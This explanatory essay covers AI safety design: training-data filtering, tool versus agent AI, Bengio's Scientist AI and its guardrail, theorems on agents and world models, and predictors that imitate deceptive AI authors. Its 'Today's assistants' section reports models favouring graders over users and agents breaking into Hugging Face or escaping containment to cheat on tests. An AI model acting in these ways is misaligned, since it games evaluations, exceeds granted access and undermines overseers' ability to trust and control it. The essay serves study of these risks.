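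O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download. In O'Brien's view, a robust solution must also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Aggressive filtering may work for a time, but a more capable model can do more with the same document.

Filtering training data can remove facts from a model, but not the ability to follow a situation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small part of the training data teaches it. They contrast this with tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge and which filtering has not reliably removed. The ability to follow a situation is even more widespread in text. Every story in which someone moves a key and every recipe in which someone drains the pasta helps teach it, so there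 is no separate set of documents to filter out.

Nobody seems to have removed this ability while keeping a model fluent enough to translate or summarise. Circuit breaking comes closest, but it targets one subject and fails when an attacker trains the model further. The small BabyLM models mostly can't tell what is in a box, but their grammar is also imperfect, and they couldn't be trusted to translate a contract. When Rofin's team stopped small models from preparing information for later words, the models kept their simple grammar but became much worse at predicting stories. The information that keeps a story coherent probably overlaps a great deal with what a model needs to use a dangerous document. A tool that summarises a patient's notes needs both, while a grammar checker that works sentence by sentence could perhaps do without them.

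### Competing with general models

Even a good narrow tool may find no customers if a general one does the same job better. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, shows how small talkie's advantage can be even on material from its own period. Talkie's chatbot version scored 22.6 on knowledge of the past, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 6.3 against 85.8 on filling gaps in texts. It scored higher than Gemini on "human authenticity", 32.1 against 27.4. In a separate comparison, which scored the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, talkie's basic version came first in every category. Some modern models did worse than guessing in this comparison because they assigned higher probabilities to answers in modern prose than to the authentic ones.

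So Gemini is the better choice for a question about 1920. But some buyers want a model that lacks certain knowledge. A historian who wonders whether people in 1913 could have seen the war coming can't learn much from a model trained on text written after it began, since any apparent foresight may be hindsight. Other buyers need only a narrow task done. A publisher that wants commas checked gains nothing from a program that can also answer chemistry questions, and may prefer a small one that runs on its own computers and never sends a manuscript elsewhere.

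Safety researchers worry about people other than these customers. Someone who wants to make a weapon will choose the most knowledgeable model available, and a publisher's grammar checker does nothing to prevent that. Narrow tools reduce this danger only to the extent that they replace general models or let developers restrict access to them. Filtering a general model is more promising because the result is still a general model. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues kept their other abilities, so a translation agency could use one and notice the missing knowledge only when translating a virology paper.

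## Language tools with broad knowledge and little agency

The opposite approach is to give a tool as much knowledge as possible but limit its agency, the degree to which it chooses actions for their effects over many steps. A printed atlas, for example, contains a great deal of knowledge and has no agency. Researchers disagree about whether a system that answers hard questions about the world can remain as harmless as an atlas.

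The engineer Eric Drexler argued for this approach in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, using translation as one example. A translator who knows some chemistry, law and local custom makes fewer mistakes, as Bar-Hillel's playpen example suggests, so developers have good reason to give a translation system broad knowledge. Even with that knowledge, the system only receives a text, returns a text and stops, and its training rewards faithful translation regardless of what readers later do with the result. Drexler concluded that even superhuman knowledge can be compatible with safety if the task is bounded, and that many such services together could do most of what people want from AI.

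Translation suits Drexler's argument because the original text determines most of the output. A system that tried to influence readers would have to mistranslate, and a second translator could catch it. The argument is harder to extend to advice, because a baker who asks whether to raise prices wants an answer that has good effects, and several answers might sound reasonable. To extend it, developers would need a system that can answer open questions without favouring any outcome.

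### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could only report probabilities and would have no preferences.

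By this standard, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a model trained only to predict human text is not. Bengio and colleagues say that developers usually add goals later, by training the model to follow instructions and earn high ratings. A prompt can also supply a goal, since the model will then write what a person with that goal would probably have written.

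Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. If $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory, $x$ a question and $y$ a possible answer, then

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T), \qquad P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D).$$

The first formula gives higher probabilities to theories that fit the data and are short, because $P(T)$ shrinks exponentially with a theory's length. The second averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one theory about a new drug has a probability of 0.6 and implies a 1% risk of liver damage, while another has a probability of 0.4 and implies a 30% risk. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 13%, which is a much better warning.

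Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the sum. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to get closer to the one correct answer with more computing power, whereas an agent trained on rewards may use the extra power to find new ways of exploiting them. "Correct" here means correct given the data and the prior, so the answer can still be wrong about the world.

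### Predicting truth instead of text

A text predictor estimates how likely people are to write a sentence, so it has to reproduce a rumour when the writer believes it. Scientist AI, which Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop, is supposed to estimate how likely the sentence is to be true. For example, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the system might assign a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

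The training data would have to change accordingly. Measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would be recorded as facts, and almost everything else as a claim made by a particular source. The system would treat the truth of each claim as a hidden variable and estimate it because it helps to explain who said what. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, acknowledge that this may not carry over to subjects where the data contain claims but hardly any established facts. They treat generalization to those subjects as an assumption to test experimentally.

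Even an accurate predictor could have an incentive to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, it proposes training the Predictor, the part of the system that outputs probabilities, only on a fixed set of data. The consequences of the Predictor's answers must not affect that training, and developers may not even choose between versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts proved after release.

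Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups by how well they meet the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

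These numbers are only an illustration, because Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ and $R$ are small but don't measure them. $R$ should be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and $C$ should be small because training doesn't reward such errors. The argument about $C$ seems weaker. To predict people well, a network has to predict how they plan, and it might learn to plan by doing so. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would still need a consistent pattern of wrong answers, which would make the Predictor less accurate. They accept that a network might hold beliefs that never show up in its verbal explanations. Their proof also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse correct answers.

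A guardrail is meant to prevent some of this misuse. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing the answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how likely certain harms are if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. If the answer adds too much risk, the system withholds it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues would lack the knowledge needed to answer, but Scientist AI contains it, so a thief who copied the Predictor without the guardrail would get that knowledge too.

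Most of the progress so far is organisational and theoretical. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In February 2026, the Canadian and German governments named its work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The safety proof followed in July. It sets requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but includes no finished algorithm for that step and no test of a trained system. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

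### What long-range goals require

Scientist AI would need an excellent model of how the world changes, because people would ask it what would follow from their actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must also learn how its environment works to be good at a wide range of long-term goals.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. When it takes an action, the next state follows with a fixed probability. For example, pulling a stiff lever might open a gate with probability $P$. A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, and its depth $n$ is the number of steps. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to that depth. The theorem says that someone who knows only which actions the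 agent chooses for which goals can work out an estimate $\hat P$ of every such probability, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. In each bet, the agent must pull the lever $N$ times and can aim for the gate to open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. If $P$ is 0.7 and $N$ is 10, the gate opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is six and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is seven. The point where it switches shows that $P$ is roughly 0.7, although the agent never states a probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

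Each pull adds two steps to the goal: one to reach the lever and pull it, and one for the result. The first action adds one more step, so $N$ pulls have a depth of $2N+1$. The table shows the largest possible error when $P$ is 0.5.

| Depth $n$ | Pulls | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

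In the second row, the formula gives $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. The third row gives the same value because the greater depth exactly offsets the failures, since $100 \times 0.5$ is also 50. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must encode fairly accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lever breaks once in a hundred pulls, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 could be off by 0.02, which is twice the true probability, so it might have learned nothing about the breakages. An agent can be very competent and still know little about unlikely accidents.

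Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but the claim that every capable agent has one depends on the proof.

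"Contain" also has a weaker meaning here than in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which requires a simple function that reads the model from a network's activations. Richens and colleagues read the model from the agent's choices over a long series of bets, so an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history would also pass their test. They say their proof doesn't show how an agent uses the model, for instance whether it plans with it.

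### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about agents that optimise only the immediate result of an action. Suppose two levers open a gate equally often. Pulling the left one is optimal whether they work 10% or 90% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from the choice. They prove that no procedure can recover even rough limits on the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, which needs to know at most which action is best.

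The theorem doesn't show that language models lack a world model, even though they predict one token at a time. It concerns what someone can infer from choices of actions, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. Predicting the next token well after every possible history also requires keeping track of hidden states, as the umbrella diary showed. And an agent that doesn't need a world model may have one anyway.

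*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of their environment. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its behaviour would reveal nothing. The estimates are also less precise. For 25 pulls, a probability of 0.5 and an agent with no failures, the largest error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

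The result about hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof gives the agent unlimited time. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the lever, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state. If every state looks the same, the agent can achieve all such goals while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

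Reliable long-range agency therefore requires a dynamics model, at least in environments that meet these conditions. Neither theorem shows that having a dynamics model makes a system an agent. A weather simulation, for example, predicts how storms develop but pursues no goals. However, a planning program with a good dynamics model needs only a goal to start choosing actions, so it may be easy to turn a knowledgeable tool into an agent.

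### The dispute over tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that developers build tools instead of agents. He made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a route and shows it to a driver, who decides whether to take it. A far more capable tool could likewise work out which action would best serve some purpose and explain its likely results and the alternatives, whereas an agent would carry out the action.

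Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* that leaving the decision to the user works for Google Maps because drivers can easily judge a route. A tool that looks for ways to cure a disease might consider billions of plans, each with many side effects, but it can show people only a few plans and mention only a few effects. To choose which ones to present, it needs to know what people care about, and that requirement is much of why a safe agent is hard to build. If users can't check a plan, their approval adds little protection.

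Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because it estimates probabilities and doesn't look for the best plan. But someone still has to decide which plans to ask about and which harms the guardrail should check for.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Even if tools are safe, people will have strong reasons to turn them into agents. A trading firm whose program waits for a person to approve every trade will lose to one whose program trades without approval. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. Even someone who only wants good answers therefore has a reason to let the system act.

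Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours agents, and they call for regulation and international coordination as well as technical safeguards. They argue that science doesn't need agents, because a system could choose good experiments by predicting what each would reveal. They also concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could ask it what an agent trying to raise the bakery's profits would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The Predictor would have no goals, but together with the user, or a program in the user's place, it would pursue one over many steps.

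### Predictors that model other AI systems

A text predictor poses another risk even if nobody turns it into an agent. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered people using a predictor to obtain work beyond human ability. A user might write the beginning of a web page from 2040 that contains the solution to a famous problem, and have the model complete it. The model has to predict who would write such a page, and the most likely author may be a powerful AI system, perhaps one with harmful goals.

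The probabilities can shift very quickly. Suppose 10% of authors in the imagined future are AI systems, half of which could write such a solution, while only one human in a thousand could. The chance that an AI system wrote it is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.98.$$

If an AI system is the likely author of a text, an accurate predictor with no goals would write whatever that system would write, including any deception. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking only for work that capable people could plausibly do, and describing circumstances in which a human author is likely. Both measures limit how useful the predictor can be. Scientist AI would estimate whether the claims in the text are true, so it would not need to imitate the author. It would still have to model deceptive systems to judge what they say.

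Predictions can also change the events they describe. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. They may leave their money there if it predicts that the bank is sound, which keeps the bank sound. Either prediction can come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should make. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence. That removes the feedback, but the answer may be less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen once the forecast is public.

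### Today's assistants

The leading AI companies mostly build agents. Their assistants can write programs, use websites and work through long tasks with little supervision. After learning to predict text, these systems are trained with reinforcement learning, which selects outputs that gain the approval of a person or an automatic grader. The Scientist AI design rules out selecting outputs for their effects in this way.

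In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

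Because the versions came from the same run, the change is good evidence about what the training did, but weaker evidence about the assistants people use, which also receive safety training. The finding suggests that developers can't make a low-agency tool just by restricting an assistant to answering questions, since its answers may still be geared toward winning approval.

Some agents have gone much further to find out how they are graded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discusses this and other recent incidents, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and pursued goals nobody had given them.

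Companies can still limit what an assistant can do. A translation agency could give it one document at a time, let it return only text, and provide no tools or memory of earlier jobs. These limits come close to Drexler's bounded service. They restrict the actions available to the assistant but don't change whatever preferences it acquired in training.

### What the three views imply

If fluent text needs no model of the world, a tool trained only to predict text may have little reliable knowledge. It could translate ordinary documents well, but its advice to the baker would mostly repeat what people tend to write about prices. It would be unlikely to achieve long-range goals, which require a dynamics model. The main risk would be that people trust its fluent mistakes, and a guardrail built from the same kind of predictor would make the same mistakes.

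If good prediction requires a world model, the tool should become more reliable as its predictions improve, at least on subjects that leave clear traces in text. But it would also learn how people manipulate one another and how AI systems behave, which makes the scenario Hubinger and colleagues describe more serious. Anyone who gave the tool a goal and let it act repeatedly might have a capable agent. Safety would depend heavily on keeping goals out of its training and on controlling who could use it and how.

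If grammar and knowledge of the world are separate abilities, developers can't judge how reliable a tool's advice is from its grammar and would have to test its knowledge and reasoning directly. They might also build knowledge and reasoning into a separate component, as Mahowald and colleagues suggested, and check what information it contains and what it passes to the language component. The risk would then depend mostly on the knowledge component and on whether anything uses it to choose actions. That risk would be easiest to control in a system designed in separate parts. In a single large network, the two abilities may overlap so much that developers can't inspect or restrict one separately.
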